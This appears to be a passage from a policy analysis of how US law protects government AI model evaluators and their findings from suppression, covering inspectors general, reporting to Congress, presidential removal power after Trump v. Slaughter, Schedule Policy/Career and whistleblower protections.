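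An evaluator at AISI cannot use this procedure, since only the accounting officer can ask for a direction and the objection has to concern spending. But the procedure would be easy to adapt. A law could let the head of a testing body demand a written instruction before withholding or changing a finding, and require that a copy go to the legislature. Some superiors would probably back down if they had to sign the instruction.

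### Would Congress be able to use the findings?

The legal objection begins with executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some communications secret from Congress. The claim is strongest for advice and deliberation and weakest for plain facts. A reporting clause for AI testers would therefore be safer if it covered results, such as "the model succeeded on 12 of 20 tasks," and left out recommendations, such as "we should restrict the model."

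The Justice Department has gone further and questioned direct-reporting clauses themselves. In a 2008 opinion on a clause much like the Taxpayer Advocate's, it concluded that the Department of Homeland Security's privacy officer need not follow the clause strictly where that would interfere with the president's authority to review the report. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which expanded the president's power to dismiss officials, will encourage such arguments. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedural rules for agencies. A clause about one official's reports is not quite a general rule, so its validity is uncertain. An administration that relied on the 2008 opinion could review a report before it went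 to Congress, without telling Congress it had done so.

A more ordinary problem is that few members of Congress could judge whether a cyber test was well designed. The weapons statute deals with this by requiring the Director to answer two easily understood questions: whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works. An AI tester could state whether it had enough time and access, and whether the model crossed the threshold. Committees that doubt the answer can ask GAO to check, as they have done with the Pentagon's tester since the 1980s.

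Partisan use is harder to prevent. Scully's threat was meant to keep numbers from Democrats, then the minority party, and an opposition party will always be most interested in findings that embarrass the administration. A member could also quote one alarming score and leave out the error margin. Sending the same full report to both parties' committee leaders on the same day would remove the advantage of getting it first. Members might still read it unfairly, but withholding findings from one party is about as partisan as quoting them selectively.

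Finally, Congress may do nothing. Committees controlled by the president's party are reluctant to fight him, and even a willing committee would struggle to act within the 30-day testing window. The Pentagon's tester gained influence because it approved test plans and because full production had to wait for its reports. An AI tester that only sent reports to Congress would have neither advantage.

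## What can an inspector general do with a suppressed finding?

An evaluator at CAISI can report a suppressed finding outside her chain of command without going to Congress. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has had an inspector general (IG) since the Inspector General Act of 1978. The IG can investigate how officials handled the finding and can see drafts and emails that Congress would struggle to get, but cannot make the department restore the finding, publish it or act on it.

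### From complaint to inquiry

Suppose the evaluator's superior changes "passes" to "approaches", as in the earlier example, but gives no reason. The U.S. Code allows an IG to investigate an employee's complaint about lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health and safety. A disagreement about how to score a test might not qualify, so the evaluator's complaint would be stronger if it said that her superior changed the finding without explanation. The IG could still decline to investigate.

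The IG may not reveal her name without her consent, unless the investigation makes that unavoidable. The law also forbids managers to punish her for complaining, unless she knew the complaint was false or didn't care whether it was true. She could withhold her name, but the federal IGs' guidance page *Do I need to disclose my identity?* warns that anonymity makes it difficult to claim retaliation later. The IG's staff also couldn't ask her for more information. At a center as small as CAISI, neither confidentiality nor anonymity would hide her very well, because few people would have seen the original draft.

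If the IG takes the case, the U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General* section gives it access to all the department's records on its programs, and only a law that names the IG can limit that access. The IG could therefore compare the evaluator's draft with the final version and read the messages sent in between. A non-disclosure agreement with a developer is only a contract, so it should not block this access. IGs can also subpoena documents, put witnesses under oath and hire their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

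Under the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter, the IG answers only to the secretary and, if the secretary delegates supervision, the deputy. Neither may stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. NIST's director has no authority over the IG.

Departments do not always cooperate with their inspectors general (IGs). *Undoing Accountability*, a Public Citizen report (Pasternak, 2026), describes a March 2026 letter in which the Homeland Security IG told Congress that the department had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases. An IG in that position can do little except complain to Congress, and complaining is risky. The acting IG at the Education Department complained in May 2025, and President Trump removed her 12 days later.

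### How the IG tells Congress

By the end of each April and October, the Commerce IG must send the secretary a report on the office's work. The secretary has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may add comments but not change it. So Congress might not learn until the end of November about something the IG discovered in April.

A faster procedure applies to "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. The IG must report these to the secretary immediately, and the secretary must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. This "seven-day letter" could reach Congress during the 30-day testing window of Executive Order 14409 if the IG confirmed the evaluator's account quickly enough.

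IGs have hardly ever sent such a letter. Federal News Network's *Issa seeks closer relationship between IGs, Congress* (2012) reported that no IG sent one between 1990 and the middle of 1998, and that only one did in the three years from fiscal 2008. Representative Darrell Issa, who then chaired the House oversight committee, wrote that IGs often treat the letter as a last resort, to push an agency's leaders into acting. If so, the threat of a letter may achieve more than these counts suggest. But a threat alone doesn't inform Congress, and some serious problems never produced a letter. One IG investigated a lavish $800,000 government conference in Las Vegas for almost a year before Congress heard about it, at the same time as the press.

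### The Hurricane Dorian inquiry

The Commerce IG has already investigated a case in which political officials undercut the department's experts. On September 1, 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Trump tweeted that it would probably hit several states, including Alabama, harder than expected. Twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service's Birmingham office wrote that "Alabama will NOT see any impacts from #Dorian". Residents had been calling the office with questions, and the IG found no evidence that the forecasters knew about the president's tweet.

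The Weather Service belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. On September 5 the president's acting chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross that the president wanted "either a correction or an explanation or both". The next day NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticizing the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the forecast probabilities.

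Peggy Gustafson, the Commerce IG, opened an inquiry one day after the statement and told NOAA to preserve its records. Her staff held 32 interviews with 26 people, including Ross and two experts on forecasting and emergency messages. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) concluded that the department had led a flawed process and made NOAA issue a statement against its own interests. Two department officials with no background in meteorology took leading roles. The department overruled NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, who objected to the line about Birmingham. The director of the Weather Service had no say in the wording.

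The department argued that it had only corrected an inaccurate forecast. The argument had some basis, since some of NOAA's maps had given parts of Alabama a 5 to 20 percent chance of tropical-storm winds. The IG examined why the department had issued the statement but declined to judge whether it was scientifically accurate. The IG rejected the department's explanation because the White House had prompted the statement and past practice gave the department no reason to correct a five-day-old tweet.

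An IG could handle the evaluator's complaint the same way, without deciding whether the model "passes" or "approaches" the threshold. The IG could ask who wanted the change, what reason they gave at the time, and whether CAISI had ever softened a similar result for a Chinese model.

The Dorian inquiry also documented pressure that nobody had put in a formal order. The IG found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened to fire NOAA staff, but thought Jacobs could reasonably infer that his job depended on obeying. Some of the evidence could easily have been lost. Jacobs had taken screenshots of his text messages because he worried that his phone would delete them, but NOAA's communications director had deleted hers. Only three of the people the IG asked for text messages had kept them and handed them over.

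NOAA commissioned a separate inquiry into whether its staff had broken its scientific integrity policy, but the American Institute of Physics reported that the inquiry did not extend to the Commerce officials who helped write the statement. The IG could investigate officials up to the secretary, but no higher. The IG's report does not mention interviewing anyone from the White House, where the request began. This gap matters for CAISI because its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office, and none of the 70 IGs counted by the Congressional Research Service covers the White House.

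### The fight over the report

Gustafson sent Ross the final report on June 26, 2020. She had agreed months earlier that the department could mark passages it considered privileged, meaning it had a legal right to keep them confidential. According to *The Department Is Actively Preventing OIG from Completing an Evaluation* (Gustafson, 2020), the department then made only general claims of privilege and would not say which passages they covered. The law requires an IG to post a finished evaluation online within three days of giving it to the agency's head, but Gustafson felt able to post only a summary. She wrote that accepting such claims would give the department a "pocket veto" over her work, and demanded precise markings by July 9.

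The department denied obstructing her, and said that it had given her unrestricted access to information and had proposed "sensible redactions" (Government Executive, *IG*, 2020). Two senators, one from each party, told Ross that they expected his staff to cooperate, according to KSL's *Watchdog says govt blocking report on Trump-hurricane flap*. The full report came out on July 9 (CNN, 2020).

The dispute delayed publication by less than two weeks, but the inquiry had taken more than nine months. If an AI evaluator's complaint took that long, she would get her answer long after the model's release. The department could also make a stronger case for withholding a report on an AI test, since it could cite classified information and developers' trade secrets as well as privilege.

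### What an IG can't settle

Congress kept IGs out of running programs because people who run a program have a conflict of interest when they audit it. An IG who repeated CAISI's test and issued a separate danger rating would be doing CAISI's job. It is safer for an IG to check whether the testers followed their own procedure, or whether somebody raised the threshold after seeing the score.

Even those questions sometimes require technical judgment. If the superior says that the model found some of its solutions on a public website, an IG has to know whether the logs support this before deciding that the explanation was a pretext. The Dorian case was easier in this respect, because the IG could show what had prompted the statement without resolving the scientific dispute.

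IGs also cannot order anyone to act. They recommend changes, and the head of the agency can refuse. The IG must post the recommendations online and list the unmet ones in the next report to Congress, which puts some pressure on the agency head to accept them. The Dorian report contained conclusions but no separate list of recommendations, so Congress had little to check later.

Some department heads can stop an inquiry on security grounds. The U.S. Code lets the Treasury secretary do this when an inquiry involves certain sensitive information. The defense secretary has a similar power, though the department's IG must tell congressional committees whenever the secretary uses it, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General*. The Act gives the commerce secretary no such power. But the agencies in charge of the classified cyber test include the Treasury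 and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. As testing moves from CAISI to those agencies, a secretary may be able to block an IG's inquiry into it.

IG offices have also become weaker in practice. Pasternak estimates that together they have lost about 12 percent of their staff since 2024. The Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis that found some IGs issued far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal 2026, and press reports that political appointees now hold management posts in some offices. In autumn 2025, budget officials withheld money from the IGs' shared council for more than a month, and several IG websites and some online forms for reporting wrongdoing went offline.

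### A general IG or a dedicated one?

Leaving oversight of AI testing to the Commerce IG would need no new law. Besides CAISI, the Commerce IG covers the Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, so the same investigator could ask what CAISI's tests showed and whether the bureau ever saw the results. But the office also has to watch the rest of a large department and may have nobody who can read the logs of an AI test.

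Congress could create a dedicated IG for AI instead. The Treasury has had a separate IG for tax administration since 1998, but that office oversees the whole IRS. CAISI is so small that its own IG's office might cost nearly as much as the center itself.

A dedicated IG makes more sense if it covers AI testing across the government. The classified test involves the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, each overseen by a different IG, none of whom covers CAISI. Congress has solved this kind of problem before with special IGs, who follow a subject across agencies. The special IG for Afghanistan reconstruction could examine all federal spending on that work, while the Pentagon's IG could examine only the Pentagon's share. But special IGs are temporary, and none is operating now. A new one for AI would also depend heavily on a single appointee, whom the president could dismiss as he dismissed many IGs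 in January 2025.

A cheaper choice would be to keep the existing IGs and give them technical experts on call. The Dorian inquiry drew on two experts, and the law already lets IGs hire specialists and ask other agencies for help. An IG investigating a model test would need people with security clearances who could start within days, so the office should choose them before any complaint arrives. Finding experts who have never worked for the developer or CAISI would be hard, since few people know how to test frontier models.

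This looks like the best of the three designs while CAISI is so small, but it would leave oversight split between departments. Congress could reduce that problem by copying its arrangement for overseas military operations, in which a lead IG coordinates the work of three offices. A lead IG for AI testing could follow a finding from CAISI to the Treasury or the NSA, though not into the White House.

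## Can the law stop a president from dismissing inspectors and watchdogs?

Reporting lines and dissent channels only work if people keep their jobs long enough to use them. As of late 2026, US law gives agency heads and inspectors general very little job security. It gives career staff more, but those the president fires anyway may have to sue, and winning can take more than a year.

### The end of protected commissioners

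Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies by letting the president dismiss them only for causes listed in law. The leading example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by statute the president may remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

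On June 29, 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, who needs subordinates to help him use it. Because the president answers to voters for what those subordinates do, he must be able to remove the ones he no longer trusts. Roberts found the same view in the first Congress, where James Madison argued in 1789 that "the lowest officers, the middle grade, and the highest" should all depend on the president. The Federal Trade Commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court. Roberts counted all of this as executive power, so Congress may not protect the commissioners from removal.

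The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Court had allowed the same protection because it saw the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts kept only that case's principle that an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power" need not be under the president's control.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with Roberts, gave a reason to doubt that protected officials are neutral experts. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, was a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. This concern applies to AI testing too, because a law against dismissing inspectors would also protect one who was too friendly with developers.

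Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision for 90 years when it created agencies, and would not have given them so much power if it had known that the president would control them. She expected dozens of commissions to lose their independence, including the NRC and the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from fired federal employees.

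### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court protected one official, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, whom Trump had tried to remove over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before she took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that five justices let her stay in office while she challenged her removal. They held that Trump had to tell her the charges and let her respond, though perhaps only in writing, before he could remove her. They did not decide whether his reason was good enough.

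The majority upheld the Federal Reserve's protection because the founding generation had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States out of the president's control. The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts may now look for similar precedents when other officials claim protection. An AI testing body would struggle to find one, because the forerunner of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, dates only from 1901 and began inside the Treasury. *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service* (2026), a commentary in The Regulatory Review, concludes that Roberts left "a dark and small room" for other independent agencies.

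### Is testing a model an executive act?

CAISI has no statute of its own, so its director never had the protection from dismissal that FTC commissioners lost. But if Congress created an independent testing body, a court might have to decide whether testing and reporting count as executive power.

Parts of the *Slaughter* opinion suggest that the law may be able to protect some inspectors from dismissal. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress do its work. A body that tested AI models and told Congress the results would fit that description fairly well. But this part of the opinion had only five votes, because Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join it.

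Other passages suggest the opposite. Roberts described investigative powers as typically executive and criticized the 1935 Court for treating the FTC as a mere aide to Congress. Sotomayor's list of agencies likely to come under presidential control includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but cannot regulate or fine anyone. If she is right about the board, an AI tester with no enforcement powers could lose its independence too.

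Whether Congress can protect an AI tester from dismissal may depend largely on what the tester can do to a developer. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". A body that tests only the models developers volunteer can reasonably argue that it does not do this, but the argument is very weak for a body that can demand access to a model or delay its release. The powers that would make an AI inspector effective would therefore also make it harder for Congress to protect the inspector from dismissal.

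CAISI's position inside the Commerce Department would weaken its case further. Roberts named that department among those Congress could "commandeer" if the Court accepted Slaughter's argument, and he plainly thought this absurd. The question is unsettled, so a testing law that depended on a director protected from dismissal would be risky.

### The dismissal of the inspectors general

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities", without giving Congress advance notice. The law has never limited a president's reasons for dismissing an inspector general, but it does require him to notify both houses of Congress 30 days in advance. Since 2022, he has also had to give detailed reasons specific to the case.

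Eight of the IGs sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them. To get their jobs back while the case continued, they had to show harm that a later remedy could not repair. Reyes concluded that they had not, because Trump could send Congress the notice, wait 30 days and lawfully dismiss them again.

Cook's case went differently because the law let the president remove her only for cause. For the IGs, the law required only that the president wait before removing them and give Congress an explanation. A president who ignores the notice law therefore risks little beyond a lawsuit and perhaps some back pay.

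Still, an IG investigating a suppressed finding could use the 30 days to finish interviews, send the secretary a seven-day letter, or brief the committees. Congress could strengthen the law by stating that a dismissal has no effect until the notice period ends, and that the IG keeps full access to records until then. A president might object that even this would, in Roberts's words, "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". But a short delay interferes with the president much less than requiring him to show cause, so it seems more likely to survive a court challenge.

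### Can the president fire career staff?

An ordinary evaluator at CAISI has stronger legal protection against dismissal than the director. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency can dismiss most established career employees only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". It has to give them notice and a chance to respond, and they can normally appeal to the MSPB. New hires on probation have much weaker rights, and these protections do not cover contractors or secondees.

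*Slaughter's Silence*, by law professor Nick Bednar, examines what the Supreme Court's ruling means for these employees (Bednar, 2026). The Court has long distinguished principal officers, such as FTC commissioners, from inferior officers, who have significant authority but work under someone else's supervision, and from ordinary employees, who have less authority. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court held that Congress may restrict the dismissal of inferior officers appointed by a department head. Roberts did not overrule *Perkins* or even mention it, so Bednar thinks the only defensible reading is that *Slaughter* covers only principal officers.

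But Roberts wrote about the president's "subordinates", which could mean almost anyone in the executive branch. He also left out a reassurance he had given in a 2010 opinion, that nothing in that opinion cast doubt on the civil service system. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that some of the language was "exceptionally broad", though she noted that other precedents still protect federal workers. At oral argument, the government's lawyer had accepted that the government's reasoning also covered inferior officers and perhaps career civil servants.

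Without waiting for the Court to settle this, the administration fired some career staff with letters that cited only Article II, the part of the Constitution that sets out the president's powers. One was Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York for almost ten years, who received her dismissal email on July 16, 2025. She says she was fired because her father, the former FBI director James Comey, is a longtime opponent of Trump.

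Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled for the dismissed prosecutor in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* on October 26, 2026. The government had argued that Congress could not limit the dismissal of prosecutors because they exercise powers that belong to the president alone. Furman answered that nearly two centuries of precedent allow Congress to restrict the removal of inferior officers, and that a lower court had no authority to discard that precedent. He found that the dismissal violated both the civil service law and Comey's right to due process.

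The ruling is encouraging for evaluators. If Congress can protect prosecutors from dismissal, it should also be able to protect people who test how well a model breaks into a network, because their work is much further from the core of executive power than deciding whom to prosecute. But one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and the Justice Department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026). Comey's First Amendment claim is also unresolved.

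Other judges have been skeptical of the government's position. Less than three weeks after *Slaughter*, a judge ruled against the firing of Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, as Parks reported in *Judge rules against Trump's firing of FEMA CFO* (2026). In early December, another judge let a fired immigration judge's lawsuit go ahead, according to Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026). George Chuzi, a lawyer for fired federal employees, argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* (2026) that the Comey and Comans rulings should help career workers who received similar letters. His work gives him an interest in that view, but the rulings support it.

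The full bench of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most MSPB decisions, has also taken up Article II firings. Its ruling will matter more to most employees than Furman's because the MSPB must follow it.

### Winning too late

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which judges whether an agency fired someone lawfully, is a weak first line of defense. Trump removed one of its members, Cathy Harris, in 2025, and the Supreme Court let him keep her out while she sued because the board probably exercises considerable executive power. The president may therefore be able to fire the board's members at will. Bednar writes that the board has largely gone along with Trump and has held that it cannot constitutionally apply the civil service law to certain employees.

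Comey avoided the board only because the government gave Article II as its sole reason for firing her. Judge Furman noted this in April 2026 when he let her sue directly in court, as Sisak and Neumeister reported in *Judge rules that fired prosecutor Maurene Comey's lawsuit belongs in federal court* (2026). An evaluator whose dismissal letter mentioned poor performance would probably have to start at the board, even if she was really fired for a finding that her superiors disliked.

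Comey won after 15 months. Furman reinstated her only on paper, with back pay up to December 20, 2025, because he inferred that she had taken another job by then. In a separate case, Judge William Alsup found that the government had unlawfully fired thousands of probationary employees, but he did not order their return because too many had moved on and some of their posts no longer existed. An AI evaluator whose skills companies want would probably have taken another job too. The law might compensate her, but her testing team would have lost her during the weeks when the finding mattered.

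Delay also affects people who keep their jobs. Bednar cites a recent survey in which only 22.5 percent of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In 2024, 72 percent had said they could do so without fear of reprisal. Differences in the surveys' wording and respondents could explain part of the gap, but a drop that large suggests that many staff do not expect the courts to protect them.

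### Schedule Policy/Career

The Trump administration has also found a way to remove job protections without relying on the Constitution. Civil service law exempts jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from these protections, which had mostly meant political appointees. In 2020 Trump ordered a new category, Schedule F, for career staff whose work fit that description. President Biden abolished it, and Trump revived it as Schedule Policy/Career on his first day back in office.

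Under the final rule that the Office of Personnel Management published in February 2026, agencies can dismiss people in the new category without the usual notice or an appeal to the MSPB, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). Those people also lose the right to take retaliation complaints to the Office of Special Counsel. The president decides which positions to move into the category. In early June he moved about 8,000, and agencies had one week to reclassify them, according to Wagner's *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management had earlier estimated that about 50,000 positions might qualify.

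It is unclear whether any of the 8,000 positions are at CAISI or NIST. Someone who only runs tests would seem to fall outside the category, but the administration reads the statute broadly enough to cover people who work with draft guidance or other unpublished policy proposals. CAISI writes guidance for the whole industry, and on a small staff the person who runs a test may also help draft that guidance.

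The government's main argument is that career officials can have a lot of influence over policy but are not accountable to voters, who cannot remove them. Managers also complain that dismissing a poor performer takes too long. The argument has some force for AI. If voters elect a president who wants lighter rules for developers, the officials who write those rules should not be able to block him by working slowly or badly.

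The argument is much weaker for someone who measures what a model can do. A new president may decide to tolerate more risk, but an election does not change whether a model succeeded on 12 of 20 tasks. Voters also need honest measurements to judge the president's decision. But one employee may do both measurement and policy work, and the rule classifies the whole position. An agency that wanted to protect its testers could keep policy work out of their job descriptions.

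The National Treasury Employees Union sued over the policy in Washington on the day Trump revived the category. The judge paused the case, then agreed in March 2026 to let the union file a new complaint within 14 days of an order that moved actual positions. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group, and four unions brought a separate case in Maryland.

One issue is whether the exemption for policy-making jobs can cover so many career staff. Since 2024 courts have interpreted such laws for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, which may help the unions. An appeals court once struck down a reclassification because the personnel agency had not shown that it was necessary. But the government has tried to avoid such review by having the president move the positions himself, because the law that lets courts review agency decisions does not apply to him.

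Congress could settle much of this by defining the exempt jobs more narrowly. It could also bar the president from moving career employees out of the protected service, as the proposed Saving the Civil Service Act would largely do. A single sentence stating that evaluating an AI model is not policy-making work would also help.

### What Congress can still require

*Slaughter* limits Congress's power to keep an official in office, but Congress still designs the agency. The Congressional Research Service lists several remaining tools, including quorums, voting rules and Senate confirmation, though some would suit an AI testing body better than others.

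A quorum rule stops a commission from acting when it has too few members. This could prevent a president from firing most of the members and letting one loyal member approve everything. But it would also let the president shut the commission down by firing enough members, and a tester that cannot issue findings is easy to ignore. A quorum rule would protect findings only if the government could not clear or restrict a model without the commission's report, because a president who shut down the commission would then be unable to do either.

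A supermajority rule could require at least one member from the opposition party to agree. But the president can now fire the opposition members, as he did at the FTC. So the rule would have to bar the commission from acting without them, which brings back the risk of a shutdown.

Senate confirmation would make it harder for the president to replace a dismissed director with a loyalist. Senators could publicly ask a nominee how they would handle a finding that embarrassed the White House. CAISI's directors have not needed confirmation, so the Commerce Department could replace Collin Burns with Chris Fall within days. But confirmation would not prevent a long vacancy, and a president may prefer an acting director who depends on his goodwill.

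Congress could combine Senate confirmation with the *Perkins* rule. The Senate would confirm the director, whom the president could dismiss at will. The commerce secretary would appoint a chief evaluator to sign the findings, and could dismiss the evaluator only for cause. This design would have only one layer of protected officials, unlike the arrangement the Supreme Court struck down in 2010, in which protected officials answered to other protected officials. It would still face a challenge after *Slaughter*, though probably a weaker one than a protected director would face.

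Congress can also discourage dismissals. A law could require the president to explain in writing why he removed a director or chief evaluator, and require the testing body to send its unfinished findings to congressional committees within a few days. The president could still fire the person, but doing so would draw attention to the findings instead of suppressing them. The duty to send findings should cover only test results, to limit disputes over executive privilege.

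Putting the testers in the legislative branch gives them the strongest protection against dismissal. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as long as it doesn't give them the president's power. GAO, whose head only Congress can remove, is the obvious model.

Placing an office in the legislative branch may not be enough to stop a president from firing its head. In May 2025, Trump fired Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, a day after her office released a report on whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work. Her office advises Congress and is part of the Library of Congress, but the president appoints the head of the Library, and the government argued that she exercised executive power. The Supreme Court let her keep working while her lawsuit continued, without ruling on who was right. A law that placed AI testers in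 the legislative branch should therefore let only Congress remove their head, and should give them no power to regulate developers.

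## What protects a government evaluator who reports that a model is unsafe?

Most US federal employees who report wrongdoing or danger rely on section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code for protection. The provision, which dates from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, forbids managers from punishing employees for certain reports, called protected disclosures, but it doesn't require anyone to act on the danger.

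Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example is a permanent CAISI employee, and her superior changes "passes" to "approaches" without giving a technical reason. She emails him that the change is wrong and that other agencies will rely on the new wording. He does not reply, so she tells a congressional office. Three weeks later he moves her from cyber testing to a project on terminology, at the same salary. Nothing she revealed was classified or a trade secret; disclosing either would have raised further problems.

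The unchanged salary doesn't help her superior, because the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* lists reassignments and any other significant change in duties as personnel actions. It is harder to say whether her report qualifies for protection.

### Does the law cover her report?

The law protects reports of roughly the same problems that an employee can take to an inspector general: lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The evaluator must reasonably believe that her information shows one of these. Her belief is reasonable if a "disinterested observer" who knew the essential facts, including any she could easily have found out, could have reached the same conclusion. She doesn't have to be right. If the logs later showed that the model had copied five of its solutions from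 a public website, the law could still protect her, unless she had ignored those logs when they were open on her own computer.

The observer has to judge "the actions of the Government", but the danger a model tester reports comes from a company's product. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) has protected reports about private wrongdoing only when they implicated the government's interests and good name. A tester who reports only that a model is dangerous therefore has a weaker claim to protection than one who reports that a superior lowered a danger rating without a technical reason and that other agencies will rely on the lowered rating.

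In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit assessed whether a danger was substantial and specific by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told the Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and roads around the capital less safe, and the Interior Department fired her. The court held that the danger she disclosed was substantial and specific.

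The evaluator could meet the timing factor if the developer planned to release the model within weeks. Severity depends on what an attacker could reach. An attack that shut down a hospital's network would threaten public health, but one that only cost a company money might not qualify, because the statute covers health and safety, not economic loss. Likelihood is the hardest factor to establish, because a score on a simulated network measures what the model can do, not how likely anyone is to use it in an attack, and the developer's safeguards may stop most attempts. Her best argument is that CAISI chose the threshold itself, presumably because it considered models that score above it dangerous.

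The law also excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless they reveal one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. If her superior had left the finding unchanged but recommended clearing the model because network defenders needed it, her objection would probably fall under this exclusion. The Federal Circuit held in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004) that an employee who calls a lawful policy gross mismanagement must point to an error that reasonable people could not debate. Few disputes over how to score a frontier model would meet that standard.

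Abuse of authority may fit her case better. The MSPB defines it as an arbitrary use of power that harms someone's rights or benefits the official or people the official favors. Softening a rating to please a developer that was about to announce an investment would qualify, but she would need some evidence of that motive.

An evaluator would have the simplest case if CAISI had a formal rule that anyone who changes a danger rating must give a technical reason in writing. The statute covers "any violation" of a rule, however small, so she would not have to argue about how likely a cyberattack is. CAISI could issue such a rule without waiting for Congress.

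### The 2012 provision on censorship

Congress seems to have had cases like this in mind when it passed the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. Section 110 defines censorship as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". Changing "passes" to "approaches" for no technical reason fits that definition well.

But the section's second condition requires the employee to reasonably believe that the censorship violates a law or rule, or will cause gross mismanagement, waste, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger. The section still helps the evaluator, because it confirms that an official's handling of technical information can cause a danger. She can argue that the lowered rating would leave network defenders unprepared, without having to treat the model as the only source of the harm. Congress could help her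 much more by deleting the second condition.

Under the 2012 law, a report does not lose protection because the employee made it to a supervisor or to someone involved in the wrongdoing. This overrode *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001), in which the Federal Circuit held that complaining to the wrongdoer was not a protected disclosure. The evaluator's email to her superior can therefore be protected, as could a conversation. Her report to the congressional office can be protected too, and the statute forbids reading its list of banned practices as permission to punish an employee for informing Congress.

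The law probably covers the evaluator if she described what her superior did and what harm could follow. If she wrote only that she disagreed with the rating, she might lose.

### Inspectors whose job is to report problems

An ordinary whistleblower has to show that a disclosure contributed to the punishment. An employee whose principal job is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing" has to show more if they made the disclosure in the normal course of duty, namely that the manager acted in reprisal for it.

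Until 2017 this heavier burden applied to anyone who made a disclosure as part of their normal duties, which would have included the evaluator's email. It probably does not apply to her now, because her job is to measure what a model can do, not to investigate wrongdoing. It could well apply to a government inspector who checks whether developers keep their safety commitments. If Congress gave CAISI the power to enforce safety rules, more of its staff might have to meet the heavier burden. Even then, the burden would not apply to what they told Congress outside their normal duties.

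The First Amendment offers much less protection. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a Los Angeles prosecutor wrote a memo questioning the accuracy of a police affidavit, and said his superiors then reassigned him and denied him a promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4, holding that public employees do not speak as citizens when they speak as part of their official duties, so the Constitution does not protect them from discipline for that speech. A test report is clearly official speech, and a court would probably treat the evaluator's email defending it the same way.

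The evaluator has a better argument about what she told the congressional office, since talking to Congress was not part of her job. But a court would still weigh her interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its office. She would also struggle to win damages. In *Bush v. Lucas* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let a NASA engineer sue his superior over a demotion that followed his public criticism of the agency, leaving such disputes to the civil service system that Congress had created.

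### How would she get her job back?

To challenge an ordinary reassignment, the evaluator must complain to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) before going to the MSPB. The OSC investigates retaliation and can ask the board to order a remedy. By law, it has 240 days to decide whether she has a case. She can take the case to the board herself if the OSC drops her complaint or hasn't agreed to seek a remedy within 120 days.

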